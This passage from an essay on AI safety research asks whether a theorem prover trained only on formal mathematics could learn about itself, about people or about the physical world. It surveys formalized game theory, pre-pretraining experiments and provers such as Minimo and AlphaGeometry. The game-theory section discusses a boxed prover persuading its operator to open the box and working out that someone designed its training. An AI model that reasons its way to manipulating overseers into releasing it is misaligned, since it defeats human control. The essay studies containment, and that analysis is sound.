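A prover would not necessarily form these hypotheses. Training rewards finished proofs, and a network can learn to avoid deeply nested ones without representing a checker. But it may still learn something about itself. AlphaProof's network, for example, estimates how many more steps a proof will take, which depends partly on how good AlphaProof is at finding proofs. This is a narrow kind of self-knowledge, and it need not involve the kind of thought Perry had in the supermarket, just as a thermostat can respond to the effects of its own actions without thinking about itself.

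### How language models know what they are

Language models have had much more help in learning about themselves. In 2024 Rudolf Laine and colleagues tested 16 of them with more than 13,000 questions about themselves and their circumstances, such as whether a prompt came from a test or a real user. All the models beat chance, but the best, Claude 3 Opus, was well below the human baseline on some tasks. These models are now far out of date, so their scores are less useful than the finding that models trained as assistants did better than the raw models they were made from, even though they were no better at general knowledge. Assistant training includes many examples of how an AI system should talk about itself, which probably accounts for much of the difference.

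Later studies found self-knowledge that did not come from descriptions. Felix Binder, James Chua and colleagues trained pairs of models to predict how one of them would answer simple questions. The model predicting itself usually did better than the other, although both had learned from records of the same behaviour. In 2025 Jan Betley, Xuchan Bao and colleagues trained models to prefer risky options, using examples that never mentioned risk-taking as a trait. When questioned, the models described themselves as inclined to take risks.

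A formal-only prover might develop a similar sensitivity to its own behaviour, since it gets a lot of practice at its task. One could test for this by letting the prover choose which of two theorems to attempt, then comparing its choices with those of a second prover that had seen the first prover's record. But Betley and Bao's models had read a great deal about people and machines before they were trained to gamble, so they already had the words "I" and "risk" to describe themselves.

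## What does formal mathematics say about people?

Lean and Isabelle libraries now contain the standard economic theory of choice under uncertainty, along with theories of competition, auctions and voting. These theories describe idealised agents that have preferences and act on them. A prover can learn an exact theory of risk from these libraries without having read about anyone who gambles.

In 1944, John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave three conditions under which one number per outcome, called its utility, can represent an agent's preferences between gambles. Rationality means that the agent can rank any two gambles and that its rankings are never circular. Continuity means that if A is better than B and B is better than C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. Independence means that mixing two gambles with the same third one, in the same proportion, does not change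 which the agent prefers. An agent meets these conditions exactly when utilities can be assigned to outcomes so that it always prefers the gamble with the higher expected utility. *Von-Neumann-Morgenstern Utility Theorem* (Parsert and Kaliszyk, 2018) verifies this result in Isabelle. *From Axioms to Algorithms* (2025) gives a Lean proof that such utilities exist and are unique, apart from the choice of zero and unit, as with temperature scales.

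Suppose a train passenger would rather arrive on time than an hour late, and would rather arrive an hour late than never. We can assign the best outcome a utility of 1 and the worst a utility of 0. If the passenger finds a guaranteed one-hour delay exactly as good as a 70% chance of arriving on time and a 30% chance of never arriving, the delay has a utility of 0.7. A train with a 50% chance of being on time, a 30% chance of being an hour late and a 20% chance of never arriving then has an expected utility of 0.5 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.71, so the passenger should slightly prefer it to the guaranteed delay. The theorem justifies this calculation but doesn't determine the 0.7, which has to come from the passenger.

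People often violate independence. In an experiment that Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky published in 1979, 80% of participants preferred a certain 3,000 to an 80% chance of 4,000, but 65% preferred a 20% chance of 4,000 to a 25% chance of 3,000. The second choice is the same as the first except that both chances of winning are divided by four, so independence requires anyone who prefers the 3,000 in the first to prefer it in the second. Parsert and Kaliszyk acknowledge such criticism of expected utility, but point out that it is still the standard theory in game theory.

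### A fare dodger and an inspector

Game theory deals with agents whose results depend on each other's choices. Bei, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *EconCSLib*, describe a Lean library for economics with more than 1,300 theorems. In simplified form, its definition of a game is:

```
structure Game (P : Type) where
  moves : P → Type
  score : ((p : P) → moves p) → P → ℝ
```

P is the collection of players, `moves` gives each player some options, and `score` turns the players' choices into a number for each player. P can be any type, so the players could be whole numbers or the symmetries of a square.

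A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one per player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own strategy. In the game below, the fare is 4, the fine for dodging it is 40, and each check costs the railway 1. The first number in each cell is the passenger's payoff and the second is the inspector's.

| | Inspector checks | Inspector does not check |
|---|---|---|
| Passenger pays | −4, 3 | −4, 4 |
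| Passenger dodges | −40, 39 | 0, 0 |

No pair of fixed choices is an equilibrium. If the inspector always checks, the passenger pays, so checking wastes money. If the inspector then stops checking, the passenger dodges, and checking is worthwhile again. Both therefore have to randomise. Let q be the chance of a check. Dodging costs the passenger 40q on average and paying costs 4, so the passenger is willing to do either only if q is 1/10. Let p be the chance that the passenger dodges. A check brings in an extra 40p on average and costs 1, so the inspector is willing to check or not only if p is 1/40.

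Given the payoffs, a prover could predict that the inspector checks one journey in ten and the passenger dodges one fare in forty. It could also predict that if embarrassment adds 40 to the passenger's loss from being caught, the expected loss from dodging becomes 80q and checks fall to one journey in twenty. Passengers would still dodge one fare in forty, because the inspector's payoffs haven't changed.

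This last prediction describes people poorly. In 2001 Jacob Goeree and Charles Holt reported experiments on a similar game, in which one player should, in theory, choose each of two options half the time. Raising one of that player's payoffs from 80 to 320 should not have changed how they played, but the share who chose the option with that payoff rose from 48% to 96%.

John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and options has an equilibrium if players can randomise. *Formalizing Scarf, Brouwer, and Nash in Lean* (Lyu and Li, 2026) checks a proof in 4,768 lines. The proof uses a rule that shifts each player's probabilities towards options that would do better. Because the rule is continuous, Brouwer's fixed point theorem implies that it leaves at least one set of strategies unchanged, and any such set is an equilibrium.

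Lyu and Li first prove Brouwer's theorem for lists of numbers that are at least zero and add up to 1. They lay a grid over all such lists. Since the total stays at 1, the rule cannot lower every number in a list, so they label each grid point with a position whose number does not fall. Herbert Scarf's counting argument then finds a small cluster of points whose labels include every position where the number isn't close to zero. As the grid gets finer, some of these clusters close in on a single list, and the rule lowers none of its positive numbers. Because the total is still 1, none of its numbers can rise either, so the rule leaves the list unchanged.

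*Nash Equilibria for Finite Games in Isabelle/HOL* (Ramos, Hulak and de Queiroz, 2026) also derives Nash's theorem from Brouwer's. Its examples include the Prisoner's Dilemma and rock-paper-scissors.

### When does honesty pay?

In a second-price auction, the highest sealed bid wins, but the winner pays only the second-highest bid. William Vickrey showed in 1961 that a bidder can never do better than bidding what the item is worth to them. Suppose the item is worth 100 to a bidder. If the highest rival bid is 80, every bid above 80 wins at a price of 80, so bidding 90 saves nothing and bidding 70 gives up a profit of 20. If the highest rival bid is 120, the bidder could win only by paying 20 more than the item is worth to them. *An Introduction to Mechanized Reasoning* (2016) presents a machine-checked version of this result in Isabelle, and Bei and colleagues have one in Lean.

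The library also includes Roger Myerson's theorem on which auction earns the seller the most. To apply it, the seller needs a probability distribution for the most each bidder would pay. If there is one bidder, whose maximum is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100, an item priced at r sells with probability 1 − r/100. The expected revenue, r(1 − r/100), is highest at a price of 50.

Voting is less tidy than auctions. Suppose that three voters rank three options as ABC, BCA and CAB. Two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A, so majority voting gives no overall ranking. Kenneth Arrow proved that the problem is not confined to majorities. With three or more options, no method of combining every possible set of individual rankings into a group ranking meets all of these conditions:

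- If everybody prefers A to B, so does the group.
- The group's ranking of A and B depends only on how individuals rank those two.
- No single voter's preferences always decide the result.

Wiedijk's *Formalizing Arrow's theorem* describes a proof in the Mizar system. Nipkow checked two more proofs in Isabelle and complains in *Social Choice Theory in HOL* that the published versions have missing details and incomplete case distinctions. Souther's *Arrow's Impossibility Theorem* (2021) announced a Lean version, written with Benjamin Davidson.

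The Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem is about voters who misreport their preferences. Suppose two people vote for A, two vote for B, and a fifth prefers C to B and B to A. Ties go to the candidate who comes first in the alphabet. If the fifth voter honestly votes for C, A wins. If they vote for B instead, B wins, which they prefer. By the theorem, every rule that picks one winner, and under which at least three candidates could win, either gives some voter an opportunity like this or makes one voter a dictator.

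Nipkow derived this theorem from Arrow's in Isabelle, and Bei and colleagues formalized it in Lean. The Isabelle file *The Gibbard-Satterthwaite Theorem* defines a rule f as manipulable if there are rankings P, a voter i and another ranking L such that replacing i's ranking with L gives a result that i ranks higher in P than the original result. This definition reduces lying to replacing one ranking with another. A prover could become very good at finding replacements that satisfy it without knowing that a voter is a person.

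### One third of the difference

Most of what these libraries leave out is numbers. *From Rules to Nash Equilibria* (2026) analyses a competitive trading card game in Lean. A Python program proposes equilibria, and Lean checks them against win rates stored as exact fractions. Lean can reject a claim about a deck if it doesn't follow from those fractions, but it can't detect a win rate that was recorded incorrectly.

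For most human activities, nobody has a table of payoffs, and money is often a bad substitute. In the ultimatum game, one person proposes how to split a sum of money and the other accepts or rejects the split. If the responder rejects it, neither gets anything. If both players cared only about money, the responder would accept any positive offer, so the proposer should offer as little as possible. In 2004, Oosterbeek, Sloof and Van De Kuilen combined 75 results from 37 papers and found that proposers offered 40% on average and responders rejected 16% of offers. According to *Social preferences across different populations*, most responders turn down offers of 20% or less, so even a selfish proposer has good reason to offer more.

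These results do not refute any theorem, because utility need not be money. In a model that Ernst Fehr and Klaus Schmidt proposed in 1999, people dislike having less than others. Suppose a responder's utility is the money received minus one third of the amount by which the proposer gets more. An offer of 2 out of 10 is then worth 2 − (8 − 2)/3 = 0, the same as rejecting it, and the responder will reject anything lower. A prover could derive this if given the figure of one third. It could also derive what responders who enjoy having less than others would do, but it cannot determine whether either kind of responder exists.

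People also differ from the idealised agents in how they reason. *Capturing the complexity of human strategic decision-making with machine learning* (Zhu, Peterson and colleagues, 2025) reports 93,460 decisions in 2,416 games with two players and two options each. Each theory was scored by how much it improved on random guessing when predicting the choices, as a percentage of the improvement from a neural network trained on the same kind of data. Nash equilibrium scored 22%. A model of cautious players who assume their opponent chooses at random and sometimes make mistakes themselves scored 82%. In the fare game, such a passenger would expect a check half the time and usually pay. Letting a network adjust the model to each game raised the score to 97%.

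Participants played each game once and received no feedback, so Nash equilibrium might predict the choices of experienced players better. But a prover that used it to predict people's first reactions would often be wrong.

### Bluffing without meeting anyone

Strategic theory can be very useful without facts about people. In 2017 Libratus, a program by Noam Brown and Tuomas Sandholm, beat four leading professionals over 120,000 hands of two-player poker. It had worked out its basic strategy, including when to bluff, from the rules of the game rather than from records of human play. Whether to keep strategic theory away from a boxed prover depends on how useful it is without facts about people.

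*Game Theory in Lean4*, another library, covers information design, the study of what to reveal to someone whose decision you want to influence. In an example by Emir Kamenica and Matthew Gentzkow, a judge thinks a defendant is 30% likely to be guilty and will convict if that probability reaches 50%. A prosecutor chooses a test but must report the result honestly. Suppose the test is positive for every guilty defendant and for 3/7 of innocent ones. It is then positive in 0.3 + 0.7 × 3/7 = 60% of cases, and a defendant who tests positive is exactly 50% likely to be guilty. The judge is perfectly rational and knows how the test works, but still convicts twice as many people as are guilty.

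One argument that the theory is harmless is that a theorem about arbitrary players is not a human model. *Thoughts on Human Models* uses that term for models based on what people say they want, what they do or what they approve of, and for imitations of human thinking. Poker is also an unusually favourable case, because its rules are known and one player's gain is the other's loss. In such a game, an equilibrium strategy is safe however the opponent thinks. Persuading an operator to open a box is more like the ultimatum game, where a player who expects the other to care only about money will usually get nothing. The prover would have no information about what the operator wants, which messages the operator can understand, or whether there is an operator.

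This second argument seems the stronger of the two for a prover that has no such facts, but it is less reassuring for a prover that has a few. The prosecutor needed only the judge's 30% and 50%, and the proposer in the ultimatum game needed only the one third. Mechanism design, the branch of economics that includes auctions, studies how to set rewards so that self-interested agents do what a designer wants. Much of that theory would be relevant to a prover that had begun to suspect that someone designed its training.

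Leaving the economics out of the training data would be easy at present. In 2024 Kudryashov listed Nash's theorem among the things Mathlib lacked, and the Lean proofs described here are in separate libraries. It would be harder to stop a prover from reinventing the subject, because a game can be defined in three lines using only types, functions and real numbers.

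## Does training on formal data alone help a model learn language or vision later?

A prover trained without facts about the world might still learn such facts quickly if it is later trained on them. Whether it does depends on its learning biases, which researchers have studied mostly in language models, using a method called pre-pretraining.

In pre-pretraining, a network briefly trains to predict the next symbol in strings generated by a small program, such as rows of matching brackets. Many researchers then discard its embeddings of these symbols and its output layer, which turns the network's final numbers into a probability for each symbol. They replace both with randomly initialized versions for an English vocabulary, keep the inner layers, and train the whole network on text. For comparison, they also train a network of the same design on the same text, starting from random weights.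 If the pre-pretrained network needs less text to predict equally well, its inner layers must have contained something useful.

In 2020, Isabel Papadimitriou and Dan Jurafsky found that networks trained on music, computer code or nested brackets adapted to Spanish better than untrained ones. In 2022, Ryokan Ri and Yoshimasa Tsuruoka extended the method to transformers.

### Brackets before English

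*Between Circuits and Chomsky* (Hu, Petty and colleagues, 2025) compared four artificial languages. One has only round brackets, as in ((())). Another has many types of bracket, which must nest properly, as in ([{}]). A third lets the types cross, as in ([{])}, provided every bracket eventually closes. In the fourth, a string is followed by an exact copy of itself, as in 123123.

Crossing brackets worked best. A model with a billion parameters was trained only on web text, for 1.63 billion tokens. A model first trained on about 0.03 billion tokens of brackets matched its final error after 1.10 billion tokens in total, or 33% fewer. Each bracket token therefore replaced about 17 tokens of text.

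Hu and colleagues used smaller models to rule out some simple explanations for why training on brackets first helps. Training on random strings first made later learning worse, so not just any initial training helps. Replacing the brackets with extra English helped less than the brackets did. Strings that copied how often single brackets, pairs and triples occur but ignored the matching rule didn't help in any amount tested. Training on too many brackets was harmful.

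They also looked for the source of the gain in the network's attention heads, which let it draw on earlier parts of a text. After training the network on brackets, they identified the half of the heads that mattered most for that task. Once the network had learned English, they switched off the other half. It predicted English better than it did with a random half switched off, though not as well as with all its heads on. The network had evidently kept using the heads it developed for brackets.

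Mita, Someya and colleagues (2026), in *Language Acquisition Device in Large Language Models*, repeated the comparison at the same size with three random seeds and found an average saving of 29% for crossing brackets. Round brackets alone gave no consistent gain. Hu and colleagues had proposed that a useful language must be hierarchical and definable in C-RASP, a small programming language for computations that transformers can carry out. Mita and colleagues designed a language that is not definable in C-RASP but has markers showing which brackets belong together. It gave a saving of 31%, which is too close to 29% to show that it is better than crossing brackets but casts doubt on the C-RASP condition.

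### Proofs before English

Rows of brackets have little in common with a formal library. In *Logic Before Language*, Cheng, Aletras and Valentino (2026) trained on formal derivations, which are more like one. They collected 247 rule schemata, which are patterns such as "from P → Q and P, infer Q". There are 49 from propositional logic, 77 from syllogistic logic and 121 from first-order logic.

A program builds each derivation backwards from the goal. If the goal is Q ∨ P, for example, the program finds a rule with a conclusion of this form and the premises G → Q, F → P and G ∨ F. It can then replace G ∨ F with premises that imply it, such as A → (G ∨ F) and A, and so on up to a fixed depth. It also makes copies with randomly renamed symbols so that the network cannot rely on particular letters. The network receives the premises, the goal and the steps so far, and has to write the next step.

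After training the model on about 2.5 billion tokens of this, Cheng and colleagues discarded the logical vocabulary and kept the inner layers, which have 220 million parameters. Adding an English vocabulary brought the total to 254 million. They then trained this model on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, alongside a model with no earlier training and models first trained on brackets or on simple algorithms such as sorting.

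Training on the derivations made the model only slightly better at predicting text. Prediction is usually measured by perplexity. A perplexity of 11 means that the model is as uncertain about the next token, on average, as if it were choosing among 11 equally likely ones. The fresh model finished at 11.183 (3.483 bits per token) and the logic model at 11.074 (3.469 bits per token). The model trained on brackets did equally well.

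The models differed more on 17 short tasks that test skills such as handling strings, forming words and reading comprehension. The logic model averaged 87.4%, the bracket model 80.3%, the fresh model 77.3% and the model that had started with algorithms 76.8%. The logic model reached 80% with 36 billion fewer tokens of text than the fresh model.

Cheng and colleagues' choice of tasks probably inflated the ten-point lead over the fresh model. They kept a task only if at least one pre-pretrained model reached 80% on it. This rule would have excluded any task that only the fresh model had learned, but it kept tasks that only the logic model had learned. They also ran the full training only once for each kind of data. All four models scored close together on a standard grammar test, which had no such filter.

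There is better evidence that the early training had an effect that lasted through a hundred billion tokens of English. When Cheng and colleagues deleted 40% of the weights from the finished models, the logic model lost 14.4% of its accuracy on the tasks and the fresh model lost 24.7%.

### Grammar, or looking back?

Hu and colleagues thought that training on brackets prepares a network for grammar, since a verb has to agree with its subject however many words come between them. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues tested this in *Synthetic Pre-Pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026), using models of 500 million to 7 billion parameters.

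The main experiment combined three model sizes with four mixtures of training text. In nine of the twelve combinations, training first on crossing brackets raised the average score on ten benchmarks by at least 0.6 points. With 3 billion parameters and one of the mixtures, the model trained first on brackets scored 62.3 after 63 billion tokens, while the model without that training scored 62.0 after 84 billion. At 7 billion parameters, the average gain fell to 0.6 points but was positive at every stage measured.

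The grammar test measures whether a model gives a higher probability to a correct sentence than to a slightly different faulty one. Scores rose in nine of the twelve combinations, but only one gain was larger than the normal fluctuation during training. Another test measures how well the model predicts a list of nouns repeated from earlier in a passage. Training on brackets improved these predictions in all twelve combinations, and seven of the gains were larger than the fluctuation. Yamaguchi and colleagues conclude that the network learns to find things far back in a text but does not learn grammar.

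Yamaguchi and colleagues support this with the "set" task, in which a model has to copy a sequence without its repeats, so that 1 2 2 becomes 1 2. Training on this task first lowered the benchmark average by 7.2 points. They suggest this is because the model needs only a running record of what it has seen and never has to locate an earlier position. The explanation is plausible but incomplete, since a model can also handle crossing brackets by counting how many of each type are still open. The test with repeated nouns is stronger evidence for their view.

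The gain also depends on the data the model is trained on afterwards. In one mixture, raising the share of mathematics from 1.3% to 17% left the gain at about 2 points. Removing the web text, which left only code and mathematics, reduced the gain from 1.9 points to 0.2. Another mixture produced no gain at 3 billion parameters even though more than three quarters of it was web text, and nobody has explained why.

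### Automata, sorting and photographs

Researchers have also used data without brackets or logic. *Training Language Models via Neural Cellular Automata* (Lee, Han and colleagues, 2026) uses a more complex version of the row of lamps. Each example is a 12-by-12 grid of cells with ten possible states. A small random network, different for each example, sets the rule for updating each cell from its neighbours. To predict the next grid, the model has to work out the rule from the earlier grids.

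After training on 164 million tokens of automata data, models with up to 3 billion parameters learned web text, code and mathematics 1.3 to 1.6 times as fast as models without this warm-up, and typically ended with 4% to 6% lower perplexity. The automata data even helped more than a warm-up on 1.6 billion tokens of ordinary text. Gains in reasoning varied more. Accuracy on school mathematics problems rose only from 36.6% to 37.9% with 32 attempts per problem, while accuracy on a collection of mixed tasks rose from 25.9% to 36.5% with four attempts.

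Jiang, Shinnick and colleagues (2026), in *Procedural Pretraining*, pretrained models on sorting, reversing, bracket matching and the cellular automaton Rule 110. In very small networks, different tasks improved different skills. Training on nested brackets raised accuracy at finding one labelled item among thirty from about 10% to 98%. Rule 110 helped most with adding ten-digit numbers written backwards, where accuracy rose from 76% to 91%, perhaps because a carry passes from digit to digit much as a change passes from cell to cell. Larger models first trained on a few million tokens of the best tasks needed only 55% of the web text, 67% of the code or 86% of the mathematics to reach the same error as models without that training.

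These results seem to conflict with those of Yamaguchi and colleagues in two ways. First, "set" was one of Jiang and colleagues' best tasks, but it greatly harmed performance in Yamaguchi and colleagues' experiments. The amount of data may explain this, since Yamaguchi and colleagues used roughly a billion tokens of "set", hundreds of times as many as Jiang and colleagues. Second, both Lee and Jiang found clear gains on code and mathematics without any web text. However, they measured how well a model predicts more code or mathematics, while most of Yamaguchi and colleagues' benchmarks are about everyday English, which a model trained only on code and mathematics has hardly seen.

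Researchers also disagree about which parts of the model carry the benefit. Lee and colleagues found that most of it came from the attention layers, and that keeping the other main layers, which process each position separately, made web text harder to learn. Jiang and colleagues found that those other layers helped most with ordinary language, while the attention layers helped most with code. The answer probably depends on the symbolic task, so training on a mathematical library might not have the same effect as training on any of the tasks studied.

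In *Synthetic Pre-Pre-Training Improves Language Model Robustness to Noisy Pre-Training Data*, Guo, Peng and colleagues (2026) trained language models first on strings generated by a thousand random neural networks of an older type, then on English text, some of which they had corrupted. A model with a billion parameters needed up to 49% less English text to reach the same error as one trained without the strings. In smaller models, training first on strings of unrelated random tokens gave almost no benefit.

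Training on formal data can help a model learn to classify photographs later. Shinnick, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Can You Learn to See Without Images?*, took a transformer that normally receives an image as a row of small patches. They fed it rows of nested brackets instead, with each symbol represented by an arbitrary list of numbers, and trained it to fill in missing closing brackets. This phase took 1% of the training budget. They then trained it on ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs. It reached 79.21% accuracy, compared with 77.49% for a network trained only on ImageNet, and could match that network with 28% fewer training images.

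On CIFAR-100, a collection of smaller pictures, they compared different kinds of symbolic data:

| Data before the pictures | Accuracy on CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|
| none | 68.52% |
| nested brackets | 71.98% |
| crossing brackets | 70.11% |
| strings followed by a copy | 66.44% |
| nested brackets in scrambled order | 67.22% |

Scrambling the brackets keeps the same symbols but destroys the matching, and a warm-up on scrambled brackets was worse than no warm-up at all. Most of the benefit of matched brackets came from the network's last four layers, whereas ordinary training on images matters most for the early layers, which detect simple visual features. The brackets therefore did not teach the network a substitute for detecting edges and textures. The result is also far from establishing the Platonic representation hypothesis, since two networks can process data in the same way without representing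 the same things.

### The same experiment with another seed

Many of these comparisons, including Hu and colleagues' largest, rest on a single training run. In *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*, Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) trained models on nested or crossing brackets and then on six European languages, using three random seeds for each setup. For the smallest models, they list 48 combinations of language, bracket type and tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens). Training on brackets first helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, it helped with some seeds and hurt with others.

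English did much better than the other languages, with consistent gains in seven of its eight combinations. Nested brackets of 128 types helped in all six languages with one of the tokenizers. The effect seems real but fragile, and earlier researchers may have been lucky to work mostly with English. These models saw only about 655 million tokens each, so their results do not refute the gains that Yamaguchi and colleagues found over much longer training, but they are a reason not to trust a small gain from a single run.

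### A habit or a fact?

A transferred fact would let a network answer some question about the world before it had seen any data about it, whereas a transferred bias only changes how much data the network needs. In the lamp example, suppose a learner assumes that a cell's left and right neighbours always have the same influence. Only 64 of the 256 rules fit this assumption, so the learner can identify one of them from six well-chosen observations instead of eight. Before it makes those observations, it still has no information about which rule runs the lamps, and if the rule is 110, the assumption will mislead it.

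The pre-pretraining results look like biases of this sort, but the experiments alone cannot show that the network learned no facts about the world. A network with a new, random vocabulary can't answer questions, whatever its inner layers contain. A better argument is that, as with a program that writes its own theorems, the weights can hold no more information about the world than the short program that generated the training strings, and a program that generates brackets contains almost no information about anything else.

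The researchers added a little information through their choice of training data. They tried brackets because sentences contain nested and crossing dependencies, and they preferred the generators that made English easier to learn. Picking the best of 16 generators conveys at most log₂ 16, or 4, bits.

An experiment with very small models suggests that the inner layers alone can supply little. Budnikov and Yamshchikov (2025), in *Transfer of Structural Knowledge from Synthetic Languages*, trained models with 8 million parameters on bracket languages, then froze most or all of the inner layers and adapted the rest to English with simple children's stories. The models then chose between two words to fill a gap in a sentence. A score of 0 means that the model gives both words the same probability, and a score of 0.69 means that it gives the right word twice the probability of the wrong one. The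 bracket models averaged between 0.14 and 0.23, compared with 0.44 for a model of the same size trained on English from the start. They had some success with prepositions, scoring 0.40 to 0.53, but on words for emotions they scored between −0.08 and 0.20, compared with 0.61 for the English model.

Each topic had only ten questions, so the individual scores are rough, and the frozen layers put the bracket models at a disadvantage. Still, the pattern is what one would expect if training on brackets gives the model a way to relate words and the stories supply all of the model's information about feelings.

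The savings are also modest in absolute terms. Hu and colleagues' best model still needed over a billion tokens of English, and Shinnick and colleagues' network still needed 72% of the images. A formal-only prover with habits like these would learn faster from a leak of ordinary data, but a few pages of text would not teach it English. These experiments do not test how much it would learn from a smaller, better-chosen leak.

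### Two solar systems

None of these studies trained a network on a mathematical library, which would supply modelling concepts as well as habits. A network that has proved theorems about orbits might learn astronomy faster than one that has only matched brackets. It might also do worse than a network with no earlier training, as models first trained too much on the "set" task did.

No published study appears to have looked for concepts of physics or people in a strong prover trained only on formal data. The closest is *Geometric Measurements of the Axiom of Choice in Neural Proof Embeddings* (2026), which trained a network to fill in hidden parts of Lean proofs, using only constructive proofs that avoid the axiom of choice. The network's error was 55% higher on one group of classical proofs than on constructive proofs it had not seen. It had therefore learned something about a style of reasoning,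 but it was not a prover, and the experiment did not look for physics. *Steering LLMs for Formal Theorem Proving* (2025) examines the internals of working provers, but these are general language models that had already been trained on a great deal of text about the world.

A direct test would start with four networks of the same size. The first would train on a full formal library, including theorems about orbits. The second would train on the same library with its files on dynamics, probability and games replaced by an equal amount of other theorems. The third would train on brackets, and the fourth would get no pretraining. Each network would then get a new vocabulary for tables of numbers and train on increasing amounts of planetary records. Half the runs would use records from the real solar system, and the rest would use records from an invented one in which gravity gets stronger with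 distance.

If the network trained on the full library learned both systems faster than all the others, its theorems about motion would have given it useful concepts. If it learned only the real system faster, something in the library would have favoured our universe, and the next step would be to find which files were responsible. If the library networks did no better than the bracket network, general habits would explain any lead they had over the fresh network.

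The same design would work for human decisions. The decisions that Zhu and colleagues recorded in simple games could replace the real planets, and those of invented players who always follow a Nash equilibrium could replace the false planets. A prover trained on game theory might well learn to predict the invented players before the real ones.

One could also test whether a simple formula can read a quantity such as a body's energy from the networks' internal activity before they see any records. The fresh network would need the same test, because such a formula can sometimes calculate the quantity even when the network has not. Using random names in the library would matter too, since a network can otherwise tell one area of mathematics from another by vocabulary alone. Each condition would need several seeds, which is feasible for networks the size of Cheng and colleagues'. But a negative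 result at that size would not settle the question for a prover strong enough to be worth boxing.

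## How strong can a prover become without world knowledge?

The strongest provers of 2026 have all learned from an enormous amount of human writing. So far, systems that start from only axioms can prove exercises from the early chapters of a logic textbook. Systems that had some human help, such as problems to solve but no proofs to copy, fall in between.

### A prover that sets its own exercises

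*Learning Formal Mathematics From Intrinsic Motivation* (Poesia, Broman and colleagues, 2024) describes Minimo, a small network that begins with random weights and the axioms of a single subject, either propositional logic, arithmetic or group theory. Minimo is given no exercises, so it practises on conjectures it writes itself. The same network also suggests proof steps and estimates whether an unfinished proof will succeed.

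Each round of training begins with the network generating 200 conjectures. A network with random weights would normally produce gibberish, so a program restricts it to symbols that can legally come next. After "2 + 1 =", for example, it can only produce an expression for a number. Every conjecture is therefore well-formed, though often false.

Minimo then searches for a proof of each conjecture, mostly exploring the branches that the network rates highly. At first, only 10% to 20% of these searches succeed, but a failed search usually proves other things. An attempt to prove 2 + 1 = 0 can't succeed, but it may establish that 2 + 1 = 3, and Minimo then records the steps as a proof of that. When Poesia and colleagues turned this feature off, the network shifted to easy conjectures, many of which ended in 0 = 0.

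Finally, the network trains on the proofs it has found. It also learns to write conjectures of a requested difficulty. Minimo measures difficulty by the probability the network assigned to a conjecture's proof. The 10% of conjectures with the least probable proofs count as hard, so the standard rises as the network improves. In the next round, Minimo has the network generate more hard conjectures.

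After five rounds, Minimo had improved on two sets of problems written by people, which it had never trained on. One came from Stephen Kleene's 1952 logic textbook and the other from the Natural Number Game. The hardest arithmetic result it proved was (n + 1) + m = (n + m) + 1, a lemma students prove on the way to showing that addition works in either order. Its inductive step took 12 lines, compared with 7 in a human proof.

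Minimo's conjectures became longer without becoming deeper. In group theory, where e is the element that changes nothing, it began with statements like e = e. By the last round, the conjecture with the longest proof was that if e = (g⁻¹)², then e² = e(e(e((g⁻¹)²))), where both sides simplify to e. Poesia and colleagues attribute this to the lack of a growing library of lemmas. Minimo starts every proof from the axioms, and a proof without lemmas can be exponentially longer than one with them.

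### Thirty-eight lemmas

Ota, Osa and Harada (2026), in *Self-Supervised Theorem Discovery in a Formal Axiomatic System*, gave a prover this missing ability. Their system has three axioms for propositional logic and one rule, which derives Y from X and X → Y. Two of the axioms are

1. A → (B → A)
2. (A → (B → C)) → ((A → B) → (A → C))

where the letters can stand for any formulas. A proof is a list of instructions for a pile of formulas. Each instruction either puts an axiom on top or applies the rule to the top two. To prove A → A, the prover puts down axiom 1 twice and then axiom 2. Applying the rule gives (A → B) → (A → A), and applying it again, with a suitable formula for B, uses up the other copy of axiom 1 and leaves A → A.

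Each attempt stops after seven instructions, which is enough for four axioms and three uses of the rule. To get further, the prover needs lemmas. At the end of each of the first five training periods, a program looks for general theorems that the prover has found but rarely proves again, and turns each into a new instruction. The prover ended up with 38 lemmas and had proved tens of thousands of theorems, including 9 of 30 problems based on Kleene's book.

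GPT-5 at its highest setting solved about 23% of the same problems in this system, and did better when given the 38 lemmas. With them it could prove A → (¬A → B), for example, which it had failed to prove before. One of the lemmas it used is not among the human problems and has no obvious purpose. GPT-5's improvement is good evidence that the lemmas are useful, but the results don't show which prover is stronger, because Ota and colleagues gave GPT-5 one attempt per problem, while their own system had up to 8.6 million search steps.

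### A billion random diagrams

In plane geometry, a prover can get much further with generated data. Suppose a triangle has two equal sides, AB and AC, and we want to show that the angles at B and C are equal. A program that only applies fixed rules to these three points may get stuck. Adding the midpoint D of BC creates two triangles, ABD and ACD, with the same three side lengths, so their angles match. Finding helpful extra points is often the hard part of an Olympiad geometry problem.

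Trinh, Wu and colleagues (2024), in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations*, trained a network called AlphaGeometry to suggest such points. A program drew nearly a billion random diagrams, deduced what it could from each, and traced every conclusion back to the points it depended on. Some points, like D above, were needed for a proof but did not appear in the theorem. The program moved these points from the problem into the solution, so the network could learn to add them. This produced 100 million theorems, about 9 million of which needed extra points. The longest proof had 247 steps.

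The rule-following program alone solved 14 of 30 Olympiad problems. It solved 15 when extra points for the diagrams came from GPT-4, 18 when they came from rules of thumb designed by human experts, and 25 when they came from the trained network. For this task, training on random diagrams helped far more than GPT-4's training on text.

*Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* (2025) describes a successor to AlphaGeometry that learned from 300 million generated theorems. It solved 42 of 50 Olympiad problems, slightly more than the average gold medallist's 40.9. The full system combined several networks, some pretrained on human mathematics, but a version with AlphaGeometry's original setup still solved 38.

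People still supplied the deduction rules and the steps for drawing diagrams. Some of these steps construct a triangle's centroid or the centre of an excircle, points that geometers had long considered interesting. Trinh and colleagues think this is why the program rediscovered several well-known theorems by chance.

### From AlphaProof to the Riemann hypothesis

AlphaProof had much more human help. Before it attempted any formal problems, its network made about 50 passes through 300 billion tokens of code and mathematical text. Hubert and colleagues call this an essential foundation for learning from the much smaller supply of formal proofs. Experts also translated about 2,500 problems into Lean by hand. A Gemini language model learned from these translations, then translated human problems into the 80 million formal ones that AlphaProof practised on. The translation took about 100,000 TPU-days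 (a TPU is Google's processor for neural networks), compared with about 80,000 for AlphaProof's main training.

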